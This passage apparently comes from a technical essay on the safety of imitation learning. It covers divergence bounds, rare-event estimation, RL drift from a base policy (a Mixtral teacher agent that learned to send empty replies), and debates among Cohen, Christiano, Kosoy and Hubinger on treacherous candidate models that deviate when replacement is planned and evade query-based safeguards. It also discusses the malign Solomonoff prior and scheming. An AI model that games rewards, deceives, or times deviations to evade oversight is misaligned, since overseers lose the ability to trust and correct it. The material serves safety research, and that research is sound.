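If the imitator assigns 1% probability to such an action and is otherwise perfect, its penalty rises by −ln(0.99), or about 0.01 nats per decision. Reducing that probability to one in a million removes nearly all of the increase, and reducing it to zero removes only another 0.000001 nats. The training pressure to remove an action therefore weakens as the action becomes rarer. But at one in a million, a system that makes a billion decisions would still take the action about 1,000 times.

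The penalty is larger when the imitator gives too little probability to an action the worker sometimes takes. If the worker takes an action 1% of the time and the imitator gives it a probability of one in a million, the average penalty is about 0.08 nats per decision, eight times what it would be with the two probabilities swapped. If the imitator gives the action zero probability, the penalty is infinite. Training therefore pushes an imitator to allow for everything the worker might do, even if it also allows for some things she wouldn't.

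*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) uses the two directions of the divergence to measure different qualities of a copy. The divergence from the original to the copy measures coverage, which is how much of the original's behaviour the copy can also produce. The divergence from the copy to the original measures realism, which is whether the copy does only what the original plausibly would. Behavioural cloning optimizes coverage, but someone worried about novel goals needs realism.

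The Hellinger distance lies between the two. It gives some protection against invented actions, but it allows an event she would never cause to have a small probability. Theorem 4 of Cohen and colleagues' online imitator limits the divergence from imitator to demonstrator, which a single possible event of this kind would make infinite. The next table compares what each guarantee allows for an event the worker would never cause:

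| Guarantee | Under the recorded conditions | In circumstances the record lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Same probabilities as hers after every history | Impossible | Impossible |
| Online imitator, while the true policy is in the top set | Impossible | Impossible |
| Within 0.000001 of hers at each of 1,000 decisions, after every history | At most 0.1% | At most 0.1% |
| Squared Hellinger distance of at most 0.0037 on recorded conditions | At most 0.37% | No limit |

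Language models can't meet the first guarantee exactly, because the formula that turns their outputs into probabilities gives every word a probability above zero, unless the designers cut off unlikely words when they run the model. In practice, it matters how small the unwanted probabilities are and what might make them larger.

### The same error rate with different consequences

Suppose two office systems each act differently from the worker in 0.3% of episodes, which the bound above permits. Each system runs a million episodes of 1,000 decisions. Of these episodes, 3,000 contain one moment when opening the files would do the most harm. An ordinary slip costs £100 and a leak costs £10 million.

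The first system errs at random. Its 3,000 mistakes fall anywhere among a billion decisions, so the expected number that fall on one of the 3,000 dangerous moments is 0.009. The second system errs only at the dangerous moments, and at every one of them:

| | Errs at random | Errs only at dangerous moments |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a departure | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Expected leaks | 0.009 | 3,000 |
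| Average cost per episode | £0.39 | £30,000 |
| Limit on that cost from the log-loss bound | £147,000 | £147,000 |

The first column assumes that any random mistake at a dangerous moment causes a leak. Most such mistakes would do something else, so the real gap is probably larger.

The limit in the last row is four times the largest possible cost of an episode, times the squared Hellinger distance. It holds if the worker always acts the same way in the same situation. It is the same for both systems because it has to hold however costs are assigned, even if every departure has the largest possible cost. It is too high by a factor of about five for the second system and nearly 400,000 for the first.

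The limit also assumes that costs have a maximum. If a leak could cost £10 billion, the limit would be 1,000 times higher for both systems. Cohen and colleagues object to capping costs for a related reason. People tolerate a one-in-ten chance of a bad event, but they try to keep the chance of a devastating one far below 1%. In the researchers' view, a rise from one in a billion to 1% should therefore worry us much more than a rise from 1% to 2%. If the cost is fixed in advance, the two rises count as almost equally bad, since each adds about one percentage point. The researchers add that a demonstrator who would never do something may have an arbitrarily good reason not to do it.

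### How far testing helps

If a system passes all of n independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate under the same conditions is below about 3/n. A system with a failure rate of 3/n would have only about a 5% chance (e^−3) of passing them all.

Testing is efficient compared with the training bound. About 1,250 test episodes without a failure would establish the 0.37% limit with the same 99% confidence, without assuming that the worker's true policy is on the list of candidates. But someone has to decide what counts as a failure and be able to recognize it, whereas the training bound covers every event at once.

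Ten thousand clean tests reduce the limit to 0.03%. If the company runs a million episodes, that limit still allows 300 leaks. To be confident of less than one leak on average, the company would need three times as many clean tests as real episodes.

Chosen deviations are harder to test for because most tests don't include the circumstances that trigger them. If replacement plans come up in one episode in 1,000, then 10,000 tests include only about ten of them. Even if the system leaks nothing in those ten, it could still be one that leaks in a quarter of such cases. The company could stage 3,000 replacement plans and, if none produced a leak, lower that figure to one in 1,000. But it would have to think of replacement as a trigger, and the staged plans would have to look real to the system.

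### Estimating events too rare to observe

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate the probability of an event that never occurs in testing. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Wu and Hilton, tested ways to estimate how often a particular word would be a small language model's top choice on random inputs. One was importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered source that makes the event common, then corrects for the change. Suppose 10% of the altered inputs produce the word, and each of those is ten million times less likely under the original source than under the altered one. The estimated probability is 10% of one in ten million, or one in 100 million.

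The other approach used the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing an input. It split the activations from each of n inputs into two parts and recombined the parts to get n² artificial cases. Importance sampling had smaller errors on average. But Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that it often finds no input that produces the rarest words and so returns an estimate of zero. That is the worst kind of error for safety purposes. Recombining activations avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, because it treats the two parts as independent when they may not be.

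Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the event's probability in stages. It finds what share of activations pass a first threshold, then what share of those pass a higher one, and so on, and multiplies the shares. Eight stages that each pass one in ten give an estimate of one in 100 million. On models with one and four layers, this method beat the recombination method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted for much more, the recombination method could do better because its errors tended to be overestimates.

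A different approach is to extrapolate from the riskiest cases. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each of many requests was to produce a harmful answer, even when no harmful answer had appeared. They then fitted a curve to the ten highest probabilities. On this curve, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks toward zero by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of requests. For example, if the worst of 100 requests has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer and the worst of 1,000 has a 1% chance, the forecast is about 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 and 13% for the worst of 100,000.

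When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten. Across a wider set of tests, the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. They assume that requests in testing and in use come from the same source, and they note that the test set may be too small to reveal how the extreme cases behave. A system that acts on a goal only when someone plans to replace it is a difficult case for this method, because other requests might show no gradual rise in risk to extrapolate from.

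Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, keep the input fixed and estimate how often the model's random choices lead to an event. They adjust a copy of the model until it produces the event often, sample from the copy, and correct the estimate for the adjustment. Training the copy requires no examples of the event, but it does need a signal that shows when the copy is getting closer to producing it. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion weights. For events rarer than one in ten million in their simplest setting, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

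The main risk is that the copy learns only some of the ways an event can happen. If it learns to leak files by email but not through a shared folder, the estimate will usually be too low, and the problem may not be visible in the samples.

Xun and colleagues tested how well current methods reproduce the full range of a rare behaviour. They generated 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts from a small model to get genuine examples for comparison. The 21 test tasks covered behaviours, such as swearing or switching language, that occurred in 10% to 0.001% of responses. Methods received only a yes or no for each response, because most bad behaviour has no intermediate stage that could guide a search. No method was both faithful and efficient. Instructing the model to show the behaviour took little compute, but the results stayed far from the genuine examples. Training on genuine examples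 gave better results, but finding those examples took a lot of compute.

These methods can measure some rare events that ordinary testing can't. But someone has to name the event first, and the methods estimate its probability only for the inputs the researchers supply. They are more useful for checking whether a system would open the files than for discovering that it has a goal nobody has thought of.

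### When later training looks for the rare act

Suppose the company runs the imitator a million times on the same task and keeps the result that scores highest on some measure, such as contracts signed. If an act has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each run and always scores highest, the company has a 63% chance of ending up with it. Selection can therefore make a rare act likely without changing the imitator.

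Reinforcement learning has a similar effect on the model itself. Developers commonly limit it with a penalty or budget on the KL divergence from the new model to the imitator they started from, the base policy. This direction keeps impossible acts impossible. If the base policy gives an act zero probability, a new model that might take it has an infinite divergence. But it doesn't keep rare acts rare. Doing something every time that the base policy does one time in a million costs ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. A smaller budget still buys a lot:

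| KL budget for the episode, in nats | Highest possible chance of a one-in-a-million act |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 13.8 | 100% |

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues study this kind of limit. They begin by warning that the demonstrator and the new model can both be close to the base policy while the new model is infinitely far from the demonstrator. Suppose the worker never opens the files and the imitator, which serves as the base policy, opens them 0.5% of the time. The divergence from her to the imitator is 0.005 nats. A new model that also opens them 0.5% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from her.

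Their main theorem shows that the base policy can leave room for something much worse than a few odd acts. It concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable policy and gives shorter programs more prior weight. Take any candidate for how the worker behaves, and any event that has never happened, such as the first email written entirely in Latin. There is another candidate that behaves identically until that event and afterwards does whatever earns the most reward. Its program is longer by

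Δ = K(reward) + K(event) + K(target) + d bits.

As before, K is description length in bits. The target is a number that sets how high a reward the program looks for, and d is a small constant for the rest of the code. Since no such email has arrived, the record contains no evidence for the original over its twin, so the twins together hold roughly 2^−Δ of the weight. When the email comes, an agent can switch to pursuing reward with a total error of about Δ bits, or 0.69 × Δ nats. If Δ is 20, the twins' share is about one in a million and the error is again about 13.8 nats.

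This result does not depend on the worker's decency. A longer record changes it only because simple events gradually get used up. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest new thing in your second month of life. They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. In practice, an agent could wait for something simple and new.

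How worrying this is depends on Δ, which nobody knows for a real network. If Δ were 1,000 bits, switching would use about 690 nats, and a total budget of 20 would prevent it. A limit on each decision is much weaker than a limit on the total, because 0.01 nats per decision adds up to 1,000 nats over 100,000 decisions. If the rule limited only the average, the agent could save those nats for the switch. The theorem shows that a reward-seeking policy fits within the budget, but not that training would find it. Its practical importance depends on the assumption, which Cohen and colleagues defend separately, that policies earning nearly the maximum reward are often dangerous.

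A different measure of distance would not necessarily help. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give the same event. They show that if the limit is on this distance, the agent raises the probability of only the actions that earn the most reward, even if the base policy copies the demonstrator perfectly. With a limit of 1%, for example, the agent can move up to 1% of its probability to an action the demonstrator would never take.

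### A teacher who stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. Using Mixtral as the base policy, they trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral also writing the student's replies. The agent earned reward when another program judged those replies positive in tone, and it had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token episode.

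With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty replies. The student then sent empty replies too, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Empty replies were unlikely at first, so the agent used much of its budget in the first few turns. Once the transcript contained several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the episode. With 10 nats, it could only partly produce the same pattern.

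A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base policy does once in about 22,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from Mixtral's imitation of them. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it rated the original Mixtral above the 10-nat agents 85% of the time and above the 20-nat agents 89% of the time.

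They also varied the length of the conversation while keeping the total divergence budget fixed. Longer conversations had a smaller divergence per token, but empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, because the switch added to the divergence only once. They conclude that developers should pay attention to the total divergence, not the average per token.

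The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can easily get simple, uncharacteristic behaviour from an imitator. It doesn't show that the best way to earn reward is generally simple. Silence happens to be simple, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether this generalizes. They ran only a few agents on one base model, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned to earn much less reward than the others. The agents conversed badly but didn't try to take control of anything.

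### Measuring from a more cautious imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base policy with a cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any policy in its top set gives it. They describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". As long as the true policy is in the top set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Any new model is therefore at least as far from the imitator as from the demonstrator, so a model within budget of the imitator is also within budget of the demonstrator. If she would never open the files, no model within a finite budget will open them.

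Nobody can yet build this base policy for a large model, because the calculation is intractable. An ensemble of several trained networks might approximate the top set, but the researchers are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the plausible candidates. The agent must also be able to refuse to act or ask for help, since the cautious imitator may give every available action a very low probability.

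The remedy could also block useful behaviour. One reader of Cohen and colleagues' paper doubted on LessWrong that imitation was more limiting than reward, since if past rewards are a good guide to a new situation, past normal behaviour probably is too. Another replied that rewards can extend further than behaviour. For example, it could be reasonable to reward an AI for curing malaria, even if it took some steps that a person wouldn't. Cohen and colleagues accept that their method could limit superhuman systems, and aim for performance that is "decently superhuman" without being catastrophic.

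Even a working version would protect only against acts the demonstrator would never or almost never take. If the worker would open the files in one episode in a million, the agent could open them every time and still stay within a budget of 13.8 nats measured from her true policy.

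## How much weight the true demonstrator has against goal-seeking rivals

The imitator that asks the worker a question whenever its plausible candidate policies disagree is safe as long as the worker's true policy is among them. To keep it there, the designers must also keep every rival with more weight, and each rival can force a question by disagreeing. The worker answers a few extra questions if ten rivals outweigh the true policy, but she may never finish answering if a trillion do.

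### One question per rival

The hard case described earlier comes from Paul Christiano's comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. In that case, each answer rules out only one wrong candidate, and the learner has to ask about all N decisions. With N = 1,000, the true policy starts with a weight of 1/1,000, and the learner needs about 1,000 answers.

Christiano thought the prior weight w of an accurate model of a real person was probably below 2^(−10^14), since describing a person might take 100 trillion bits or more. If the number of questions a learner had to ask grew in proportion to 1/w, no one could answer them all. Learning theorists usually hope that the number of questions or errors will grow only with the logarithm of 1/w, and for some purposes it does. Cohen replied that a learner that averages all its candidate models by weight has a total error of about ln(1/w),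 which is 13.8 nats when w is one in a million. At the same w, a learner that follows only the heaviest candidate can make up to a million mistakes, because it may have to rule out a million candidates one at a time.

The averaging learner can be unsafe even though its total error is small. In the earlier example, a treacherous hypothesis with 99% of the weight led it to open the company's files, and that mistake would add only ln(100), or 4.6 nats, to the total.

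Cohen expected the number of questions to be logarithmic at first, because most wrong candidates would soon make mistakes and be ruled out. That would leave the true demonstrator and rivals that could predict well but deviated on purpose. From then on, the number of questions would depend on the true demonstrator's weight relative to theirs, not on its tiny original weight. Christiano agreed that the early phase would probably go this way, but wanted a theorem that covered it, because the whole argument now depended on it.

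### Kosoy's voting rule

Vanessa Kosoy answered with a rule that has a definite limit on questions. Her sketch covers yes-or-no decisions and candidates that always give the same answer in the same situation. The designers supply two numbers. The first, δ, is a lower limit on the prior weight of the true policy. The second, ε, is an upper limit on the combined prior weight of all malign candidates, meaning treacherous hypotheses and any others that would steer towards disaster. The learner then proceeds as follows:

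1. It discards every candidate with a prior weight below δ.
2. For each decision, it adds up the prior weights of the remaining candidates that predict "yes", and does the same for "no".
3. If one total exceeds the other by more than ε, or if all the candidates agree, it acts on the larger total.
4. Otherwise it asks the demonstrator and discards every candidate that predicted her answer wrongly.

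The malign candidates can't decide the vote in step 3. Even if all of them are on the winning side, removing them lowers that side's total by at most ε, and it still wins.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.001. If candidates weighing 0.70 predict that the worker will accept an invitation and candidates weighing 0.30 predict that she won't, the learner accepts without asking. If the totals are 0.502 and 0.498, it asks her, and her answer removes about half the weight. After ten questions, at most 0.011 remains. Each surviving candidate weighs at least 0.001, so there are at most ten of them, and every further question removes at least one. Nine more questions are therefore enough to leave only the true policy, so the learner asks at most 19 questions, however many decisions it makes.

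Suppose the true policy and nine treacherous candidates are left, each with a weight of 0.001, when someone plans to replace the system. The nine predict that the worker will open the files. Their combined weight exceeds the true policy's by 0.008, which is less than ε, so the learner queries the worker. She refuses to open the files, which eliminates all nine. If the designers had guessed 0.005 for ε, the learner would have opened the files without querying her.

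In general, the number of questions is of the order of

log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

The first term covers the questions that halve the total weight. The second is the number of candidates of weight δ that fit into a total weight of ε. The second term is usually the bigger concern, since ε = 10^−9 adds only about 30 halvings to the first.

Christiano agreed that this settled the number of questions for a demonstrator who never varies. He expected something like (ε/δ)² for one who varies, because a treacherous candidate could then shift its probabilities slightly instead of making one obvious false prediction. In the example, that would mean on the order of 100 questions instead of ten. Cohen was a little less sure that the result would be easy to extend to a demonstrator who varies, because a series of probabilities can shrink towards zero and still have an infinite sum, as 1/t does. That can't happen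 when every probability is zero or one.

The rule also assumes that a predictor built only from harmless candidates is safe. Kosoy herself noticed a problem with a similar assumption, because actions from different harmless candidates can be dangerous in combination. One candidate might put the client files in a shared folder that only staff can open. Another might make that folder public because it predicts that the folder will hold brochures. Neither would do both, but a learner that followed the first on Monday and the second on Tuesday would leak the files.

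### Whether a treacherous program is longer

Christiano gave significant probability to ε/δ being 2^100 or more, and believed that Eliezer Yudkowsky would agree. At 25,000 answers a year, the office worker would need about 5 × 10^25 years to answer 2^100 questions. If each extra bit of program length halves the prior weight, the ratio reaches 2^100 when the treacherous candidates are only 100 bits shorter than the truth. In a model a trillion bits long, 100 bits is one part in ten billion. Christiano thought it would be surprising if the shortest honest and treacherous models were that close in length.

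Cohen's best guess was that the treacherous model would be longer, because it has to compute what the worker would do and also decide when to predict something else. He argued that the part that computes what the worker would do is, by itself, a shorter model that never deviates.

Christiano answered that a part of a program need not be shorter than the whole, because a short program can search for a long one and then run it. For instance, the code that trains a chess program by self-play is far shorter than the millions of weights it produces, which the program uses to choose its moves. Similarly, a short program that reasoned well might work out a description of the worker much longer than itself. If that program also had an aim of its own, it would be a treacherous candidate shorter than a direct description of the worker.

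One could then remove the short program's aim and use its reasoning alone as an honest model. Christiano said the real difficulty was showing that this always works. If it did, designers would need no special method against treachery, because they could use the shortest model that fitted the data. Cohen said he mainly held this view, and worked on the asking method in case it was wrong.

The two lengths are probably closer than Christiano's figure suggests. If the aim drives the program's reasoning, nobody can just delete it, but replacing it with "predict what the worker does" should take few extra bits. If the difference were ten bits, one treacherous candidate would have about 1,000 times the truth's weight. But ε is the combined weight of candidates with every possible aim, so a million equally short aims would add another 20 bits. Nobody has a way to measure the difference or count the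 aims for a realistic prior.

Cohen also argued that a single rival with a million times the truth's weight can be stopped with one question, since one wrong prediction rules it out, and that the danger comes from having a million rivals. Christiano replied that a rival 100 bits shorter than the truth comes with about 2^100 others, because there are 2^100 ways to add 100 bits to its program without making it longer than the truth. The added bits might do nothing, but they might also specify when to deviate, and 20 bits are enough to pick out one decision in a million.

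### Whether rivals would deviate together

The count of ε/δ is a worst case in which each question removes only one rival. If 1,000 rivals all deviate on the same decision, one answer removes them all. Cohen and Christiano disagreed about which case is more likely when the rivals include planners that choose when to deviate.

Cohen expected many rivals to deviate at the same moments, because some decisions matter far more than others. An administrator's login, for example, is more useful for almost any goal than a lunch invitation. Spreading out the deviations would help the rivals as a group by wearing out the person who answers the questions, but the first rival to deviate would be ruled out before it gained anything. Economists call this kind of shared benefit a public good, and people tend to supply too little of it when each contributor bears the burden alone.

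Christiano replied that a decision is a good time for a rival to deviate only if the learner is unlikely to ask about it. If so many rivals target the administrator's login that the learner is 99.99% certain to ask, a rival would do better to choose a day when the learner is less likely to ask. He compared the rivals to firms choosing which country to sell in. However attractive one country is, they won't all sell there if that drives profits to zero while they could still make money elsewhere. He thought that if the learner can ask a billion questions and faces a billion competent rivals, the company should expect to lose at least as much as it would from a deviation at the billionth-best opportunity.

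Cohen thought this had the order of events wrong. The learner computes each candidate's prediction first, then queries the demonstrator if any plausible candidate disagrees, so it doesn't have to guess in advance which decisions are dangerous. While the true policy is in the top set, any deviation triggers a query, whether or not other rivals deviate too. A planner that accounted for this would have no good time to deviate, and could only wait in case the designers later made the learner less cautious. Cohen also cared more about the share of decisions that needed a query than about the total number of queries, and by that measure rivals that waited long enough would do little harm.

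Hubinger suggested that the rivals might coordinate by all predicting correctly until the true policy dropped out of the top set, then deviating at once. Cohen replied that the true policy would never drop out with a cautious enough setting, and would drop out soon with a careless one. Another participant thought that a planner might sacrifice itself if it preferred another rival winning to the experiment ending. Cohen doubted that many would, since a world arranged to suit a random rival would probably be worth almost nothing to the others.

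Cohen correctly describes how the learner works, so a deviation can't succeed while the true demonstrator is in the top set. But this doesn't reduce the number of questions much if the prior contains a great many programs with different dates written into them, because those programs would deviate on different days regardless of when a clever planner would choose to.

A malign candidate may also do harm by forcing the system to ask the human a question. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski calls this problem close to a deal-breaker for methods that act only when their candidates agree. The candidate could force a question just when a self-driving car has to swerve, or when the human is likely to answer badly. Christiano raised a related worry that many safe systems might stop to ask at the same time. Kosoy's rule assumes that asking is never dangerous, though she said people should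 question this.

Designers can't ask all the questions during a trial period either. A rival may wait until some short program halts, and the longest such wait grows faster than any computable function of the program's length. Demski concludes that a person may have to be available for as long as the system runs.

### Simulated beings in a simplicity prior

In 2016, Christiano argued that treacherous candidates might dominate the Solomonoff prior. This prior treats every computer program as a candidate explanation of the data, halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, and ignores how long it takes to run. Some very short programs simulate whole universes. Mark Xu's 2020 exposition, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. To make predictions, such a program must also specify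 where in its universe to read the output, perhaps from one cell at regular intervals.

If the simulated universe runs for long enough, intelligent beings might evolve in it and gain control of that cell. They could realize that someone elsewhere might be using a prior like this one to make important decisions, so they could pick an important world at random and write its data to the cell. If they happened to pick the office worker's emails, their universe would become a candidate that fitted her record perfectly. They could then write a false prediction when it would help them most, such as one that gave them control of a powerful AI.

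Cohen and Hutter agree that such a candidate exists but deny that it would have much weight. The beings must sample from some distribution over important worlds they could exploit, but a program could sample from that distribution directly, without simulating any beings. With or without the beings, a program must specify which world was sampled and where in that world the data came from, so those bits cancel. They think the rest of the program is much shorter without the beings, who must also be willing to spend resources on a scheme whose success they could never check.

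In an exchange with Cohen before that paper, Christiano doubted that the direct program would be shorter. It has to define what makes a prediction important, including that someone is making it with this very prior. The indirect route needs only simple physics and some readable spot that life can control, because the beings living there work out the rest. Neither side has real figures, but invented ones can illustrate how much the relative weights depend on program length. Suppose a simple universe with life takes 150 bits, the readable spot takes 50, and the beings devote one-billionth of their output to the scheme, which adds about 30 more, for a total of 230. The beings then have 2^70 times the weight of the direct program if a direct definition of importance takes 300 bits, but the direct program has 2^30 times their weight if it takes 200.

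Cohen and Hutter add that if the explanation with the beings were the simpler one, we should believe it about our own lives too. Kosoy made a similar argument but later withdrew it. Christiano had replied to her that the simplest program that predicts well may have to reason about which parts of the world matter, but that this gives us no reason to think reality works that way.

Kosoy then proposed changing the prior. Each bit of a program's physics would still reduce its weight, but the rule for where to read the data would come from a large random machine, so a short rule would add little weight. The beings would then lose the advantage of being easy to locate. Christiano was wary of trying to write down the right prior, because an attacker might exploit any remaining gap. Kosoy was more hopeful because she thought most flaws in a prior would affect the truth and its rivals about equally,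 leaving ε/δ much the same.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth gives the argument some credence, with many reservations, because a predictor using the Solomonoff prior doesn't expect to be running on a computer inside the world it predicts, and an attacker might be able to exploit this mistake. One commenter there pointed out that nobody can run the ideal predictor, so the argument may not apply to the approximations people actually build. David Matolcsi responds to that kind of doubt in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case*, where he argues that the argument doesn't depend on the Solomonoff prior. In his version, outsiders could also manipulate a superintelligent predictor that always tries honestly to find the most likely outcome.

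All of these versions of the argument need a predictor that gives serious weight to detailed theories about who might be producing its data. Such theories would do little to help a model imitate office emails, and a network that does a fixed amount of computation per word couldn't simulate the history of a universe. The argument matters more as a warning about proofs that assume an ideal simplicity prior.

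### Counting the possible goals

A simpler argument for a large ε is based on counting goals rather than on the details of programs. Few goals would make a planner value good behavior in training for its own sake, but almost any long-term goal could give it a strategic reason to behave well. In his 2023 report on scheming AIs, Joe Carlsmith took this argument seriously as a reason to expect some trained models to scheme, though he called the count hazy.

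Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that the same reasoning implies neural networks can't learn at all. Suppose a network trains on ten yes-or-no questions and then faces ten new ones, which can be answered in 1,024 ways, only one of them completely right. If every way of fitting the training data were equally likely, the network would do no better than chance on the new questions. Real networks do much better, so training must strongly favour some ways of fitting the data over others.

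Hubinger replied that one should count programs or settings of the weights instead of behaviours. A network that memorizes its training data needs many specific weights, so there are few ways to build it. This answers the objection about learning, but the count is of little use unless we know how much weight each kind of model receives from training, which is the same unknown as ε/δ. The bound by Bengio and colleagues also depends on such a quantity, the share of dangerous Predictors before training.

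Like Hubinger's comparison of goal lengths, the argument is weaker for imitators, because an imitator may not need a goal at all.

### Whether gradient descent resembles Bayes

Developers train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts one set of weights to reduce the penalty on the training data and keeps no list of candidate models. When Hubinger first read the paper by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, he complained that it assumed away the whole problem, since nobody can guarantee that a trained network reasons like a perfect Bayesian. Rohin Shah pointed out that the Bayesian calculation in the paper represents the training process, which might itself select a treacherous model. Hubinger accepted this and said he was much more excited about the research.

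He still thought the method would be hard to apply. He argued that if gradient descent resembles Bayesian learning at all, it resembles picking the single candidate with the most weight under some preference for simplicity, whereas the method's safety comes from comparing several candidates. A local search finds whichever well-behaved model is easiest to reach. If it never reaches the true policy, the method can't use that policy to check the model it found. He expected developers to keep using local search however much computing power they had, because it finds a good model with much less computation.

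Kosoy thought this contrast was too sharp. In her view, any learner that does well on limited data must approximate Bayesian learning, in the sense that one can prove good limits on how much data it needs for some broad prior. No one has yet proved such limits for large networks, but she saw that as a general gap in deep learning theory. She also suggested practical substitutes for a list of candidates. Designers could train many networks from different random starting points, or add noise to the training. For each prediction, they could also train a network to predict the opposite and see how much harder that network was to fit to the data.

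Hubinger answered that separately trained networks tend to behave alike, and seem to become more alike as they grow. If so, 100 networks may agree because they all share a fault. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* makes the same objection and also cites the cost of training many networks. If one training run in ten produced a safe model, and the runs were independent, ten runs would include at least one safe model 65% of the time, and 44 runs would do so 99% of the time. But if the outcome depends entirely on the training method, and one method in ten always gives safe models while the other nine never do, a method chosen at random has only a 10% chance of producing a safe model, no matter how many times it is run.

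| Training runs | Chance of at least one safe model, if runs are independent | If the method decides everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 44 | 99% | 10% |

Cohen granted that an ensemble of networks could make correlated errors, and claimed to have solved the problem only for idealized Bayesian learners. But he thought Hubinger was too pessimistic about local search. He argued that people generate several explanations and test them against each other, and that a system that settled for the easiest model to find could hardly do science. He thought local search could still reach human-level intelligence, though less efficiently. Hubinger replied that the search process doesn't need to be able to compare hypotheses itself, just as evolution produced people who can do science without being able to do it. In that case, the comparison would happen inside the trained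 network, where a rule like Kosoy's can't access it.

Christiano raised the issue of how much compute the learner needs. A network normally runs one model at a time, but a learner that compares its candidates has to run them all, which could multiply the compute for each decision by ε/δ. A ratio of ten might be manageable. A ratio of 1,000 would give developers a strong reason to use a single network, even though a company could easily answer 1,000 questions.

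Hubinger seems right that ordinary training doesn't supply what the theorem needs, but Kosoy also seems right that another method might. The most useful evidence would show whether networks that agree on ordinary data still disagree when one of them has a hidden fault. If they do, an ensemble can prompt a question at the right moment without covering every plausible candidate.

### When the true policy is not on the list

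Both the theorem and Kosoy's rule need the candidates to include the demonstrator's true policy or something that predicts equally well. Otherwise, δ is zero and ε/δ is unbounded. Cohen thought this was less of a problem for an imitator than for a system that must model the whole world, because the imitator can be bigger than the person it copies. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* counters that even if Demski's brain had only 100 neurons with ten meaningful settings each, an exact copy would be just one of 10^100 candidates.

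In practice, a designer would have to rely on a close approximation of the true demonstrator, and a treacherous rival that predicts slightly better could outweigh it. Suppose the closest harmless candidate gives the worker's actual decisions 99% of the probability that a rival gives them. It then falls about 0.0145 bits further behind the rival with each decision. With α at 0.001 and equal starting weights, it leaves the top set after about 690 decisions. Over the 50,000 decisions in her two-year record, it falls 725 bits behind. Only an extremely small α would then keep it in the top set, and such an α would also make the learner keep an enormous number of other candidates.

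Rohatgi and colleagues showed that misspecification can mislead ordinary training even when no candidate is treacherous. Kosoy hoped to handle the problem with infra-Bayesianism, a theory she works on in which a hypothesis can describe the parts of the world it can model and leave the rest open. A harmless candidate could then survive without predicting everything about the worker. Christiano was unsure whether this would work.

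Cohen's argument about program length suggests another reply. If a rival predicts the worker better than the closest harmless candidate, the part of the rival that makes those predictions could itself be a harmless candidate, and a rich enough list would include it. That candidate would predict as well as the rival and disagree with it when the rival deviated. But this works only if that part can predict as well without the rival's aim, and Christiano doubted that it can.

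## What experiments on trained networks show

Chess is good for testing whether copying a planner produces a planner, because the demonstrator can be a program whose planning researchers can inspect. Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, chooses moves by searching possible continuations, guided by a neural network. Part of the network is a policy that gives each legal move a probability. Developers train this policy to match how often the search tried each move, so the network without the search imitates a planner.

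### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied a version of the network that learned from the searches of an earlier model. Without any search, this version is rated over 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that it solves and a weaker network doesn't. Each puzzle has one winning line, consisting of a move, the opponent's reply and a third move.

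The researchers tested which squares mattered by changing the board slightly, for example by removing a piece, and recording the network's internal numbers for one square. They then inserted those numbers into its calculation for the original board. Doing this for the square where the third move would land reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average at one layer, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, the one with the largest effect in each puzzle reduced the log-odds by only 0.55 on average. The researchers also read the third move's destination from the network's internal numbers with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy.

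This is good evidence that the network looks ahead in these puzzles, but Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles where looking ahead should help, and they didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found signs that the network considers several lines and processes positions up to seven moves ahead, though this depends heavily on the position.

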